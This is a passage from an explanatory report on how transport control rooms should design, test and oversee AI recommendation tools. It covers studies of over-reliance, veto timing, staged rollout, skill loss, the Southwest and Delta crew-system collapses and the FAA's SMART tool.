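A control room can choose whether controllers see a tool's proposed plan immediately or have to think first. Buçinca and colleagues (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested the second approach, called "cognitive forcing", with 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement for it. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time.

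Some participants immediately saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation. Others had to give their own answer first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see the suggestion. Another group had no AI.

| Share of answers naming the right ingredient | No AI | Suggestion at once | Forced thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Meals on which the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

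Forcing people to think reduced the share of wrong AI suggestions they followed from 64% to 48% (p = .003), but people with no AI still did much better on the meals where the AI was wrong. For the complete decision, which included the replacement, the drop from 30% to 26% was not significant. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly either, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer asking for an answer first over a simple delay.

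Forced thinking helped when the AI was wrong but hardly changed the overall result, so it also seems to have made people less accurate when the AI was right. The averages imply that in those cases people found the ingredient about 72% of the time if they saw the suggestion at once and about 67% if they had to think first. At those rates, forced thinking gives more right answers only if the AI is wrong in more than about one case in five. This is a rough estimate from rounded averages, but it suggests using forced thinking when a line is blocked and the tool is often wrong, and leaving it out for routine delays.

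Later tests are less encouraging. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment in which 373 people judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Three forcing designs failed to reduce the influence of biased recommendations, particularly among people who do not enjoy effortful thinking. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), people who had to answer reflective questions still tended to follow the AI when it was wrong. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) notes from earlier research that people often find the most effective designs frustrating or cumbersome.

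The order in which people see information matters even when they don't have to commit to an answer. *First Impressions* (2026) studied people reading customer reviews and AI summaries of them. The summaries had the most influence when people saw them first. People who had already read the reviews often did not change their opinion. This is also why thinking first could increase under-use, because a controller who has already settled on a plan may dismiss a better one from the AI.

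When the controller has no time to write out a plan first, the control room could instead ask for one important fact, such as how long the controller expects the repair to take, before the tool shows its plan. Answering takes a few seconds, makes the controller think about the weakest part of the forecast, and gives the tool a better estimate if the controller has just spoken to the repair crew. None of these studies tested this shorter version.

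### Evidence for and against each option

In 2023 Tim Miller, a computer scientist, proposed a larger change, which he called "evaluative AI". The tool would show the most plausible options and the evidence for and against each, without recommending any, and the person would decide which to explore. Miller argued that this fits how people make decisions better than a recommendation does.

*From Evidence to Decision* (2024) tested the idea with 302 laypeople, who judged whether the prices of 12 houses were low, medium or high. The AI was wrong about half of the houses. One group saw its answer with the supporting evidence, another saw the same evidence without the answer, and a third saw the evidence for and against all three price levels. The researchers counted any agreement with a wrong answer as over-reliance.

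| | Answer and evidence | Evidence for the hidden answer | Evidence for all three levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over-reliance | 74% | 54% | 53% |
| Under-use | 18% | 41% | 24% |

Showing evidence for all three levels reduced over-reliance by about 21 percentage points but raised under-use by about seven. The whole task took no longer, at around 18 minutes. Hiding the answer without showing the alternatives was a poor compromise, because people could not tell what the evidence supported and often ignored it.

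But strong evidence for a wrong option can mislead people just as a wrong recommendation can. In a follow-up with 95 people, the evidence for one house pointed strongly to the wrong price level, and everyone who saw the evidence for all three levels chose that wrong level.

*An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) found no benefit from offering people evidence for and against. In the experiment, 375 people in Germany estimated the chance that each of four strangers earned more than the median income. Their score was the average squared difference between the stated chance and the truth, so lower was better. People who saw only the AI's recommendation scored 0.173, those without AI 0.200, and those who could open evidence for and against 0.230, but these differences were not significant (p = .154). People with access to evidence took 52 to 57 seconds per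 decision, compared with 41 seconds for the other groups. Only 63% of those who had to click for the evidence opened both sides every time.

The two results may differ because the AIs differed in accuracy. If both kinds of error count equally, the figures in *From Evidence to Decision* imply that showing all the options reduces errors only when the AI is wrong in more than about 24% of cases. Its AI was wrong in 50% of cases. Kornowicz's model would have been wrong for five of the 20 people in its test set, or 25%, so showing all the options should make little difference there. The tasks also differed in other ways, so this may be a coincidence.

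In either case, offering several options seems more suitable for major disruptions than for everyday delays. The experiment with novice traffic flow managers is consistent with this, since one recommendation produced better results than three when the tool was reliable.

### GridOptions: a shortlist for power-grid operators

TenneT, which runs the Dutch high-voltage grid, has put a tool that offers operators several options into a working control room. Viebahn, Kop and colleagues explain in *GridOptions Tool* how it helps operators prevent overloaded power lines. Operators can often relieve a line by changing connections at substations, which costs far less than paying power stations to change their output, but there are too many combinations to examine by hand.

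The first version covers nine substations and plans the next day from the evening before. It has five aims:

- keep power flows low in normal operation
- keep them low if one part of the grid fails
- change the connections at as few times of day as possible
- keep the substations' internal connections simple
- make each change small.

GridOptions tries many sets of weights for its aims and finds the best plans for each set. It then groups similar plans and keeps the best few from each group, so that operators can choose between plans that differ in substance. This leaves about 20 to 30 plans a day. The operator chooses from a table that shows how heavily each plan loads the lines in every hour and how many substations it changes.

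Viebahn and colleagues report that fairly simple plans often cut the load on congested lines by 10–20%. They also found that generating new plans every day took too long and that operators had to understand each unfamiliar plan thoroughly before using it. TenneT therefore started with a fixed shortlist of plans. The tool recalculates how each one would perform the next day. Engineers look for better plans separately and review them with operators before updating the list, perhaps once a month.

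Faster computers would solve only the first problem. *Reinforcement Learning Based Power Grid Day-Ahead Planning and AI-Assisted Control* (2023) describes a research assistant that suggests actions in under three seconds, but operators would still have to understand its suggestions. The shortlist could suit railways well, since the Dutch have ready-made plans for almost every blockage. A tool could score those plans against that day's trains, crews and repair estimate.

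GridOptions still does less than Miller proposed. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* recommends adding estimates of uncertainty and letting operators enter their own plan to compare with the tool's. Mussi and colleagues also want rail and air traffic tools to give evidence for or against the controller's ideas. None of this work measured over-reliance or under-use, so the case for offering several options still rests on studies of laypeople judging houses and incomes.

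### Is there time to check?

All these designs take time, and trains and aircraft keep moving while a controller reads. The earlier rule for when to check a recommendation counted the cost of the check but ignored the good plans that a check can lead people to reject. With both included, checking pays when

$$p\,d\,L - (1-p)\,f\,G > c\,t$$

The symbols *p*, *d* and *L* keep their earlier meanings. The new ones are *f*, the chance that the check leads the controller to reject a good plan, and *G*, the loss from doing so. The check takes *t* minutes, and *c* is now the loss from each minute of waiting.

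Suppose a tool recommends a new timetable after a train fails. The chance that the plan is bad is 10%, and a five-minute check catches 60% of bad plans, each of which would cost 900 delay-minutes (the minutes lost by all the trains together). The check also leads the controller to reject 5% of good plans, at a cost of 300 delay-minutes each. The average gain from checking, before counting the wait, is

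$$0.1 \times 0.6 \times 900 - 0.9 \times 0.05 \times 300 = 54 - 13.5 = 40.5$$

If few trains are waiting and each minute of checking adds eight delay-minutes, the five-minute check adds 40 and is just worthwhile. If each minute adds 15, the check adds 75, and the controller should accept the plan without it. A check that catches as many bad plans would then be worthwhile only if it took less than 2.7 minutes.

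The gain from checking rises quickly as the tool becomes less reliable. If 30% of its plans are bad, the gain is 151.5 delay-minutes, and the five-minute check is worthwhile even if each minute of checking adds 15 delay-minutes. But in the original example, a controller who is over-cautious and rejects 20% of good plans cancels the gain entirely, even if the check takes no time. Room A's staff, in the imaginary control room, rejected about 22% of good plans.

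Nobody will know these values precisely during a disruption, but a control room can estimate them beforehand from its records and simulator, and give staff a simple rule, such as "check any plan that cancels trains while a line is blocked". The formula also treats every minute of delay as equally harmful, but the harm may jump when a crew reaches its working-hours limit or a train passes the last station where it can turn back.

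Mussi and colleagues call this cut-off the "last time to decide": the deadline minus the time needed to carry out the action. If a train reaches a junction at 08:20 and the signaller needs three minutes to arrange a new route, the last time to decide is 08:17. If a recommendation arrives at 08:13, the signaller has four minutes to decide and cannot complete a five-minute check, however much it would save.

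The control room should therefore decide in advance what happens at 08:17 if nobody has chosen. If the tool's plan goes ahead by default, the tool has authority to act unless someone vetoes the plan, even if it only makes recommendations according to its manual.

The calculation can also help decide how much authority to give the tool. Where checking is rarely worthwhile, as with small retimings, the tool can act unless a controller vetoes the change. Where checking is worthwhile and there is enough time, a controller should approve the plan. The difficult cases are those where checking would be worthwhile but there is no time for it. On the railway, the safe default may be to hold the train at a red signal, although this causes delay. Air traffic controllers don't have that option, so they need a plan they have checked beforehand.

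### Balfe's ten principles

A tool needs more than good timing to be easy to control. Balfe and colleagues drew ten design principles from their research on signalling automation, and Golightly and Dadashi applied them to tools for managing rail disruptions.

| Principle | What it means for a disruption tool |
|---|---|
| Reliable | It works consistently from one disruption to the next |
| Competent | It gives correct results from the information it has |
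| Visible | Each role can see all the information its decisions need |
| Observable | Staff can see what the tool is doing and the state of the disruption |
| Understandable | Staff can make sense of its behaviour in the current situation |
| Directable | Staff can easily change its plan as events change |
| Robust | It copes with many kinds of disruption |
| Accountable | Controllers remain responsible for overall performance |
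| Proactive control | It helps staff see the later effects of a plan |
| Skill degradation | It helps staff keep their skills, partly by being useful on ordinary days |

Golightly and Dadashi drew several requirements from these principles and their own research on disruptions. Controllers must be able to change the tool's parameters repeatedly. If the repair estimate rises from two hours to four, or the priority changes from punctuality to getting stranded passengers home, the tool should recalculate the plan without controllers having to start again. Controllers should be able to see the reasoning behind each option, and they should remain accountable for the result. The tool should indicate when a disruption is beyond its capabilities.

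The principles are a useful checklist for buyers, but they are not evidence that a tool that meets them will reduce either error. They can also conflict. Showing staff in every role all the relevant information may overload them, and more settings give people more to adjust under pressure. Most importantly, accountability depends on several of the other principles, because it is unfair to hold a controller responsible for a plan they could not see, understand or change.

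### What European rules require

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design "high-risk" AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. The article does not set an acceptable rate of over-reliance.

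Article 14 applies to most aviation and rail tools only indirectly. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes safety components in road traffic management and electricity supply, but not in rail or air traffic management. Rail and aviation products remain governed by their own safety laws, and the European Commission must take the Act's high-risk requirements, including human oversight, into account when it writes new rules under those laws. A tool that only reduces delays may not count as a safety component. Freight dispatch software, for example, does not become high-risk just because the lorries it dispatches use public roads.

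*EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that amendments made in 2026 moved the deadline for the listed high-risk uses back 16 months to 2 December 2027. A second deadline, in August 2028, covers AI in regulated products. The human oversight duties for the listed uses did not change. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) criticises the amendments as largely cosmetic and says they mainly bought time. For most rail and aviation tools, however, the relevant date is when their own regulators adopt rules.

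The EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, classifies AI by how it shares work with people. Level 1 AI gives a person information (1A) or supports their decisions (1B). Level 2 AI works in a team with a person and can act, either under the person's direction (2A) or with more freedom under supervision (2B). Level 3 AI decides and acts with little or no human supervision. A tool that waits for a controller to accept its plan would normally be Level 1B, while one that acts unless vetoed would be closer to Level 2B.

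In November 2025 EASA published its first formal proposal for rules on trustworthy AI in aviation, designed to match the AI Act's high-risk requirements. EASA planned a second proposal to apply the rules to particular parts of aviation.

### A veto in name only

Critics object that rules like these can protect a company more than its passengers. Suppose a tool changes the timetable unless a controller vetoes the plan within ten seconds, and reading the plan takes a minute. The controller can catch almost no bad plans, but the log records by name who let each one through, so the company can blame that person when a plan goes wrong.

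*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) warns that poorly designed oversight creates an illusion of control by giving people responsibility without the power to prevent harm. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (Benk and Sokol, 2026) argues more broadly that when a tool offers one answer to accept or reject, it has effectively made the choice, and the person never gets to question the goals or the alternatives. This applies even if the person has plenty of time.

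One reply is that a veto can be real if the controller has the time, information and authority to use it, as the South American controllers did when they called back the diverting aircraft. This justifies a veto only where those conditions hold, and Mussi and colleagues acknowledge that it is still an open question how far human oversight is feasible.

Gaube and colleagues offer a more useful reply, that not all oversight has to happen in real time. They distinguish real-time oversight of single outputs from systemic oversight, in which people study results over days or weeks and change the system, and from compliance oversight, which enforces rules and contracts. An engineer who finds that a tool ignores crew hours and corrects it has far more control than a controller with ten seconds to veto each plan. But the correction can only prevent future bad plans, so the control room still needs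 a safe default for the current one.

Responsibility could lie with whoever can change the outcome. If a manager allows the tool to act faster than anyone can check, the manager should answer for that decision, and the supplier should answer for faults in the software. Some people would instead keep even a weak veto over the tool so that someone remains answerable.

A company can test whether its controllers' veto works in practice by including bad plans in a simulation run at the speed and workload of an actual disruption, then counting how many the controllers stop. If they stop only four of 50, the company should record that the tool makes these decisions and either limit what it may do or give controllers more time.

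## Training staff and preparing for the tool's failure

Before the tool affects a real service, a control room should find out how many of the tool's bad plans its staff can stop. It can do this by introducing the tool in four steps: testing it alone, running it silently beside the staff, rehearsing disruptions in a simulator with planted errors, and then releasing it in stages.

### From recorded disruptions to live use

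| Step | What happens | What the results must show before the next step |
|---|---|---|
| Test the tool alone | Engineers run recorded and invented disruptions through it | Its plans break no hard rules and usually beat what staff did, with disruptions scored separately from routine delays |
| Run it silently | It works from live data, but controllers don't see its recommendations | It copes with late and missing data, and its plans arrive before the last time to decide |
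| Rehearse in a simulator | Controllers use it at a realistic workload, and some recommendations are deliberately wrong | Controllers do better with it than without it, stop the most harmful errors, and can carry on when it disappears |
| Release it in stages | One desk or shift uses it for routine delays, and later for disruptions | Service and workload are no worse than at desks without it, and reviewers find no new kind of error |

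These conditions follow from the research on reliance, but the order and the thresholds are a matter of judgment.

Testing a tool on recorded data can make it look better than it is, because staff often fill in missing entries afterwards. A test on last winter's storm may use repair estimates and crew positions that nobody had at the time. In silent running, the tool works from the same incomplete data as the controllers, who don't see its recommendations. Their own decisions are recorded too, so an evaluator can replay both plans without asking controllers to write theirs down.

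A short run of good results proves little. If a tool makes *n* independent recommendations and none is dangerous, the true share of dangerous ones could still be as high as about

$$\frac{3}{n}$$

at 95% confidence. Sixty safe recommendations are therefore compatible with a danger rate of 5%, and ruling out a rate above 1% takes about 300. Recommendations made during a single storm are not independent, so a silent run of a few months will rarely settle how the tool behaves in disruptions. The invented cases and the simulator have to cover the rest.

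The planted errors should include mistakes the tool made during the silent run and conflicts it fails to flag. The rehearsal also needs good plans that look wrong, such as cancelling a punctual flight to save several others, because staff who expect errors may start rejecting everything unusual. If twelve controllers each face five planted errors, the rehearsal provides 60 cases. But errors must be more frequent than in real life to produce that many, so staff will probably be more alert than on an ordinary shift and catch more of them.

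Staff in neighbouring roles should take part too. Dressler, Holmgren and colleagues (2026), in *ATO Human Factors Impact Assessment Analysis Report*, describe a Dutch simulation of trains that drive themselves while a driver supervises. The workload of traffic and network controllers rose because the information from the trains did not fit their traffic management system and procedures. A test with drivers alone would not have shown this. Dressler and colleagues recommend rating the readiness of staff and the organisation as well as the technology, and finishing training before the system goes live. Twenty-two drivers and controllers from the simulation ranked a system that works as most important to them in such a change, followed by a say in its development and enough training.

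The release should start with routine delays, since people seldom turn to a tool in an emergency if they don't use it every day. But a good record with late trains does not show that the tool can handle a blocked line, so the control room should treat disruptions as a separate release with its own evidence. After a major software update, engineers should repeat the stored test cases and a short silent run, because what staff learned about the old version may not apply to the new one.

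### Air traffic software takes the trainees' exam

Project Bluebird, a partnership between the air traffic company NATS, the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Exeter, is developing AI agents that control simulated aircraft by themselves. In *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control*, Carvell, Thomas and colleagues (2026) tested the agents against the standard that human beginners must meet, using an adapted version of the five-month basic course that NATS gives new trainees under the UK regulator's rules.

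Trainees practise on about 30 simulated exercises in fictional airspace, then take an exam with exercises they have not seen. Instructors grade six areas: safety, controlling, planning, coordination with neighbouring sectors, communication, and human factors such as resilience after a mistake. The researchers left out communication and human factors. The agents sent their instructions through software instead of by radio, and the researchers fixed the agreements with neighbouring sectors in advance.

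Each agent controlled three 30-minute exam exercises. An instructor watched each exercise, graded every area on a four-point scale and wrote down the reasons. A certified assessor then read the reports together and gave the final grades. To pass, a candidate needs a satisfactory grade in every area.

The agent Hawk follows rules that its developers drew from expert interviews and training material. Falcon uses optimisation to search for safe and efficient flight paths.

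| Satisfactory grade in | Safety | Controlling | Planning | Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January 2025 | No | No | No | Yes |
| Hawk, January 2025 | No | No | No | No |
| Hawk, August 2025 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

When grading safety, the examiners found problems that a simulator would have missed if it only counted how often aircraft came closer than the legal minimum. According to their comments, neither agent let this happen. But trainees must also *ensure* separation, which means giving instructions that keep aircraft apart even if the wind changes, a pilot responds late or the controller says nothing more. In their comments on Hawk, the examiners listed six failures to do this and one unsafe instruction.

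The grades also seem reasonably dependable. At least seven instructors independently graded each of 19 recorded runs, some by human trainees and some by software agents. The instructors agreed fairly well (Kendall's *W* = 0.64, where 1 is perfect agreement), and they graded the agents about as consistently as they graded the trainees.

Hawk's improvement is harder to interpret. An examiner wrote in January that its plans did not always take the bigger picture into account, and the developers then changed its rules to identify conflicts earlier. This was a good use of the exam report, but Carvell and colleagues describe only one set of three exam exercises. If Hawk sat the same set twice, its developers had detailed feedback on those exercises before the second attempt.

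People graded the two agents, but no controller worked with them, so the test did not measure rates of over-reliance or under-use. It also did not show whether a controller could follow an agent's plan or take over halfway through. Falcon's solutions looked less like the techniques that trainees learn, which lowered its marks and might also make it harder to predict. Even an agent that passed fully would only have matched a trainee who has finished the first course, and trainees need more training before they control real traffic.

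### How UK controllers learn whom and what to trust

Procter and Rouncefield (2025), in *Trustworthy AI*, studied how controllers use the tools they already have. They observed two UK operations rooms and some simulator training, and talked to instructors and 12 controllers, usually for about an hour. One controller said that at least half of the possible conflicts a tool displayed were never conflicts, and that the skill lay in weeding them out. Another thought a tool was right 90% of the time and knew when to be careful.

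Procter and Rouncefield call this knowledge "trust contours", by analogy with a map that marks higher and lower ground. Controllers build this knowledge from their own experience and from tips shared within their "watch", a group that works the same shift pattern. Watches therefore differ in how they use the same equipment.

Procter and Rouncefield's next paper, *Trust & Air Traffic Control* (2026), adds trust in colleagues and in the institution. Controllers who know a colleague's style well leave more unsaid and take shortcuts that move aircraft through faster. With a stranger or someone newly qualified, they spell out their intentions and work more formally. They still give the stranger a basic level of trust because they trust the training and checks that every controller has to pass. When they doubt a tool, they compare it with other tools and draw on what they know about how it works.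 They are also trained never to rely on tools alone.

A qualification gives staff in such a control room a basic level of trust in a new colleague, but a new AI tool has no equivalent. A regulated test like the one for Hawk might one day provide it. Staff have to build the rest of their trust through experience, which they don't get from silent running because they don't see what the tool recommends. A control room could therefore replay some of the silent recommendations at the end of a shift, so that staff start to learn where the tool does well or badly before it can influence them.

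Introducing the tool to a whole watch together also makes sense, since its members learn from each other. The tips they share can be wrong, though, or out of date after an update, so someone should collect them, check them against the records and pass the sound ones to the other watches.

These studies describe how controllers build trust, but they don't measure whether that trust is justified. A controller who rates a tool at 90% may never have checked that figure. The two papers come from the same project and probably share some fieldwork, so the second does not independently confirm the first. The tools mostly detected conflicts, and a controller may find it harder to judge a complete plan than a warning about two aircraft.

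### Practising on the tool's mistakes

People can build this knowledge faster if their training includes the tool's errors. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of automated decision aids*, trained 24 people to run a simulated industrial process with an aid that diagnosed faults. Everyone knew the aid could be wrong, but only some saw it give wrong diagnoses during training. The researchers then recorded how much of the relevant information participants checked before accepting a diagnosis. Those who had seen errors checked more, although checking was still incomplete overall. People who checked little were more likely to follow a wrong diagnosis.

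This result is more hopeful than the earlier finding that instructions and training do not prevent automation bias. The findings may differ because participants experienced the errors themselves, but the experiment was small.

The kind of error people meet in training also affects how they later use the aid. For *Experience of automation failures in training* (2016), Sauer, Chavaillaz and Wastell trained 45 people for three and a half hours on a similar task. The aid was always right for one group, sometimes gave wrong diagnoses for another, and sometimes missed faults for the third. A week later, all three groups faced both wrong diagnoses and missed faults. People who had trained with missed faults were especially likely to follow a wrong diagnosis. They may have learned to watch for faults the aid did not report, but also to trust any diagnosis it gave. The groups' differences in trust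 disappeared during the test, so a trust questionnaire at the end of a course would be a poor guide to later behaviour.

A dispatcher would need to practise both with a tool that misses a conflict and with one that recommends turning a train at a closed station, because practice with one kind of failure will not necessarily prepare them for the other.

A morning of training on dramatic errors could also leave controllers unwilling to use a tool that is usually right. In the second experiment that Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch report, failures changed people's behaviour more than a run of correct advice did. Trainers should therefore state how often each error occurs and in which conditions. Woroch and colleagues found that slides with this kind of information helped busy novices.

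In a good exercise, the controller makes a decision and then immediately learns which fact the tool lacked. The same weakness appears again later in a different disruption, mixed with sound recommendations, to test whether the controller has learned when the tool fails or only remembers the example. All three experiments used simulated technical processes, so a transport operator would still have to measure whether the exercise lowers its own staff's error rates.

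### What people forget when the tool does the work

Checking a recommendation requires much of the skill needed to produce one, and people may lose that skill if they seldom use it. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) asked 16 airline pilots to fly a Boeing 747-400 simulator with different amounts of automation. Their instrument scanning and aircraft handling were mostly intact, even among those who rarely practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks that automation normally handles, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, working out the next navigation step and recognising a failed instrument.

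Replanning a railway or an airline is almost entirely mental work. A controller has to remember where the crews are and whose hours are running out, and work out how a cancellation at noon will affect the evening schedule.

Evidence from medicine suggests that skills can decline within months. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres before and after the centres began using AI for some examinations. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of these colonoscopies before the change and 22.4% after it. The researchers did not assign patients at random, so a change in patients or workload could explain some of the fall.

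How much of the work a tool does probably affects how well people manage without it. In the experiments by Manzey and colleagues, people had trouble returning to manual work only after using the most highly automated aid. A tool that proposes a plan may therefore leave controllers better able to work without it than one that carries the plan out, provided that they still think the plan through.

There is little direct evidence about loss of skill in transport control rooms. Only one of the 14 publications that Dressler and colleagues reviewed lists it as a barrier to introducing new systems, though the few train drivers in their questionnaire ranked it among their five main concerns. Procter and Rouncefield raise it for UK air traffic controllers, who must control traffic for at least 14 hours a month to stay qualified for a sector, and suggest rotating roles and keeping controllers in hands-on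 work.

An hours requirement protects skill only if the hours involve decisions. If the regulator counted time spent watching an agent direct aircraft, a controller could meet a 14-hour requirement without resolving a single conflict. A control room could instead log how many disruptions each person has replanned unaided, in live work or in the simulator. On quiet days, it could also reverse the usual order by having the controller make the plan and the tool check it.

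### Two airlines that lost track of their crews

A company can become dependent on software even if its staff are competent, because there may be too few of them to do the work by hand. This happened at Southwest Airlines in December 2022 and at Delta Air Lines in July 2024. In both cases, the crew software could not produce a usable plan during the disruption, which is a different problem from a person believing a bad AI recommendation.

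A winter storm that began on 21 December 2022 forced Southwest to cancel nearly all its flights at Denver and Chicago Midway for about a day and a half. A quarter of its flight crews started work at these two stations, its largest. Crews generally fly three-day sequences called pairings, so when a crew is stuck in Denver on Thursday, flights in other cities lack a crew on Friday and Saturday.

In *Strengthening Airline Operations and Consumer Protections*, the airline's chief operating officer, Watterson (2023), told US senators that the crew software never stopped running. But late cancellations arrived faster than schedulers could update crew assignments, and the software needed up-to-date assignments to reassign crews. It also had no function for repairing a large backlog of broken pairings.

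Murray, the president of the pilots' union, gave evidence at the same hearing. In *Strengthening Airline Operations and Consumer Protections* (2023), Murray quotes the chief executive as saying that the technology was "having to solve problems that were already in the past". A separate program replanned aircraft and passengers with little regard for crews, so its plans could contradict those of the crew software. Murray also points out that other airlines used the same crew product in the same storm without trouble, and blames Southwest's outdated processes. The union had an interest in criticising management and Watterson in defending it, but they agree about the software's limits.

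Staff fell back on telephones, pencil and paper. Pilots waited on hold for hours to report where they were, and schedulers matched crews to aircraft by hand. The airline flew 517 aircraft empty to reposition them. On 26 December it gave up on the full schedule and decided to cancel two-thirds of its flights for the next three days. It used those days to move crews and aircraft into place, and returned to a full schedule on 30 December.

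The U.S. Department of Transportation's *DOT Penalizes Southwest Airlines $140 Million for 2022 Holiday Meltdown* (2023) reports 16,900 cancelled flights and over two million stranded passengers. The legal document behind the penalty, the department's *Order 2023-12-11* (2023), gives almost the same figure for flights "cancelled or significantly delayed", while Murray counts 16,700 cancellations. The department penalized Southwest for poor customer service, late notifications and late refunds, so the penalty is not an official finding about the crew software.

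Delta's collapse began on 19 July 2024, when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled Windows computers around the world. According to Delta Air Lines' *July 2024 operation* (2024), more than half of the airline's systems ran on Windows, and its technicians had to repair and restart each affected system by hand. The system that puts a full crew on every flight needed the most time and manual support. In *An update to Delta customers from CEO Ed Bastian*, the chief executive said that a crew-tracking tool could not process the number of changes caused by the shutdown. Travel Weekly's *Why the CrowdStrike crash hit Delta harder* reports that without this tool, the airline could not see where its crews were.

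By 23 July, Delta staff had cut the backlog in the crew-tracking system by 75% in 36 hours, and 1,500 employees across the airline had volunteered for extra shifts. Delta cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days, according to a company filing reproduced by Board Cybersecurity (2024). Webster (2024) notes in *Southwest's crisis 2 years ago should have been a warning to Delta* that Delta returned to normal about four days after most other airlines. The US government closed its investigation in June 2026 without seeking penalties, according to Reuters' *US closes probe into 2024 Delta Air Lines meltdown* (2026).

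A storm and a faulty update have little in common as causes, but both airlines then faced a backlog that grew faster than people could clear it. Suppose 100 crew changes arrive every hour and staff can process 60. After ten hours, 400 are waiting. The time needed to clear them is

$$\text{hours to clear} = \frac{\text{backlog}}{\text{changes processed per hour} - \text{new changes per hour}}$$

Staff catch up in ten hours if new changes fall to 20 an hour, but need 80 hours if they fall only to 55. In practice it takes even longer, because waiting crews reach their legal limit on working hours and cause further changes. This is why cancelling two-thirds of the flights helped Southwest more than working harder on the original schedule would have.

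Beyond the software, Southwest's response included a dashboard that warns managers as the operation approaches set limits, and extra staff who can be called in at the first sign of a crew backlog, according to Watterson. The airline later spent $112.4 million on its operations control centre, including software that helps aircraft and crews recover together, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Order 2025-12-4* (2025). Between 2022 and the first nine months of 2025, it rose from sixth to third for punctuality among the ten largest US airlines. The department credits the investment, but a punctuality ranking does not show whether the airline could now cope with another mass cancellation.

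### A fallback drill

Murray asked for full-scale simulations and exercises that include front-line staff. A fallback drill is an exercise of this sort, in which staff lose the tool during a disruption and have to keep the service going. It should begin with the signs that the tool is outside its range, since staff may otherwise notice too late. Both collapses and the earlier research suggest several:

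- its picture of crews or vehicles is older than the time in which plans change
- it recommends something that is already impossible, such as using a crew that went off duty an hour ago
- changes arrive faster than in any test the tool has passed
- its plans arrive after the last time to decide
- two tools give plans that cannot both work
- controllers suddenly reject far more recommendations than usual.

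None of these signs proves that the tool is wrong. The control room should set a limit for each in advance, such as 15 minutes for the age of the data, so that staff don't have to argue about it while the backlog grows.

Any controller should be free to stop using the tool at their own desk immediately. The shift supervisor should decide whether to switch it off for the whole room, with a named deputy for when the supervisor is busy. Staff also need an assurance that nobody will blame them for switching it off on reasonable grounds, or they may hesitate, as some British signallers did.

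Switching off the tool without reducing traffic can make things worse, because there may be too few staff on duty to run a full service by hand. The supervisor who switches it off therefore needs the authority to cancel or hold services at the same time, or a way to immediately reach someone who has that authority.

The drill should remove the tool in the middle of a disruption, after staff have relied on it for about an hour. Akhtar's *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into Airline Operational Control Centers*, a conceptual paper by a flight dispatcher, repeats a warning that when AI support disappears, staff can face a sudden jump in workload while poorly aware of the situation. A drill that starts with the tool already off would not reproduce either problem.

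Without the tool, staff must still be able to find every crew and vehicle and know how long each crew can legally work. They must keep the service safe while they plan, and decide early which services to cancel, in batches instead of one at a time. They then need a workable plan for the next hour or two that they can pass to drivers, pilots and neighbouring control rooms. This plan need not be as good as the one the tool would have produced on a normal day.

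At each drill, an observer should count how many changes control room staff process in an hour. If they manage 60 and a bad storm brings 100, they will need to start cancelling services or call in more people before new changes exceed 60 an hour. Comparing counts between drills would also show whether skill is fading, which is a better guide to how often to hold drills than a fixed interval.

The exercise ends with staff switching the tool back on. Before they do, someone has to check its data on crews and vehicles against the actual situation, because the tool will otherwise plan from outdated data. That check needs a record that does not depend on the same systems. At Delta, according to Travel Weekly, 60% of the most critical applications ran on Windows, and so did their backups. An hourly printout of crews, their locations and their remaining duty hours would still have been available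 after the CrowdStrike update.

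## Judging a tool in live use: the FAA's SMART system

In autumn 2026 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs the country's air traffic control, expanded a new recommendation tool from three airports to the whole country in 50 days. The tool, called SMART (Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories), mainly advises the people who manage traffic flow. The few results the FAA has published show very little about whether staff rely on the tool at the right times.

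### What SMART does

Airlines and the FAA often plan from different data at different times, so they may not notice that too many flights need the same airspace until some of them are at the gate, taxiing or already in the air. The FAA fact sheet *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)* describes a tool meant to find these clashes earlier. It combines airline schedules with weather, airport capacity and airspace conditions, predicts where traffic will build up, and recommends routes and departure times before flights leave. It updates its forecasts during the day.

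Suppose a line of storms limits a stretch of airspace to 40 flights an hour, and 50 flights plan to use it between 17:00 and 18:00. A tool like SMART might recommend that six of them fly around the storms and four leave later.

SMART draws on about 200 data streams, including controller staffing, according to Ryan's *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide* (2026). In June 2026, the FAA chose Air Space Intelligence to build SMART under a 12-year, $875 million contract, described in Reuters' *US FAA taps ASI for software overhaul to improve flight schedules* (2026). The contract also pays for Flow Management Data and Services, a larger platform that includes SMART.

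The FAA's *MODERN SKIES* (2026), which announced the contract, explains that managers at the national command centre will use the larger platform to adjust flights and steer them around severe weather. SMART, by contrast, is supposed to prevent congestion before departure. Much of its work is therefore ordinary planning, although the fact sheet also promises faster recovery from bad weather. Good results on ordinary days would not show that SMART can deliver that recovery.

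The FAA started using SMART on 21 September for Reagan National, Dulles and Baltimore/Washington airports. At the time, the agency expected to use it nationwide by 2028 (Kavi and Demirjian, 2026, *F.A.A. to Roll Out New A.I. Tool for Washington Airports*). On 10 November it announced that it would use SMART in the airspace of all 22 en route centres, which control aircraft flying between airports.

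### Three approvals before a flight changes

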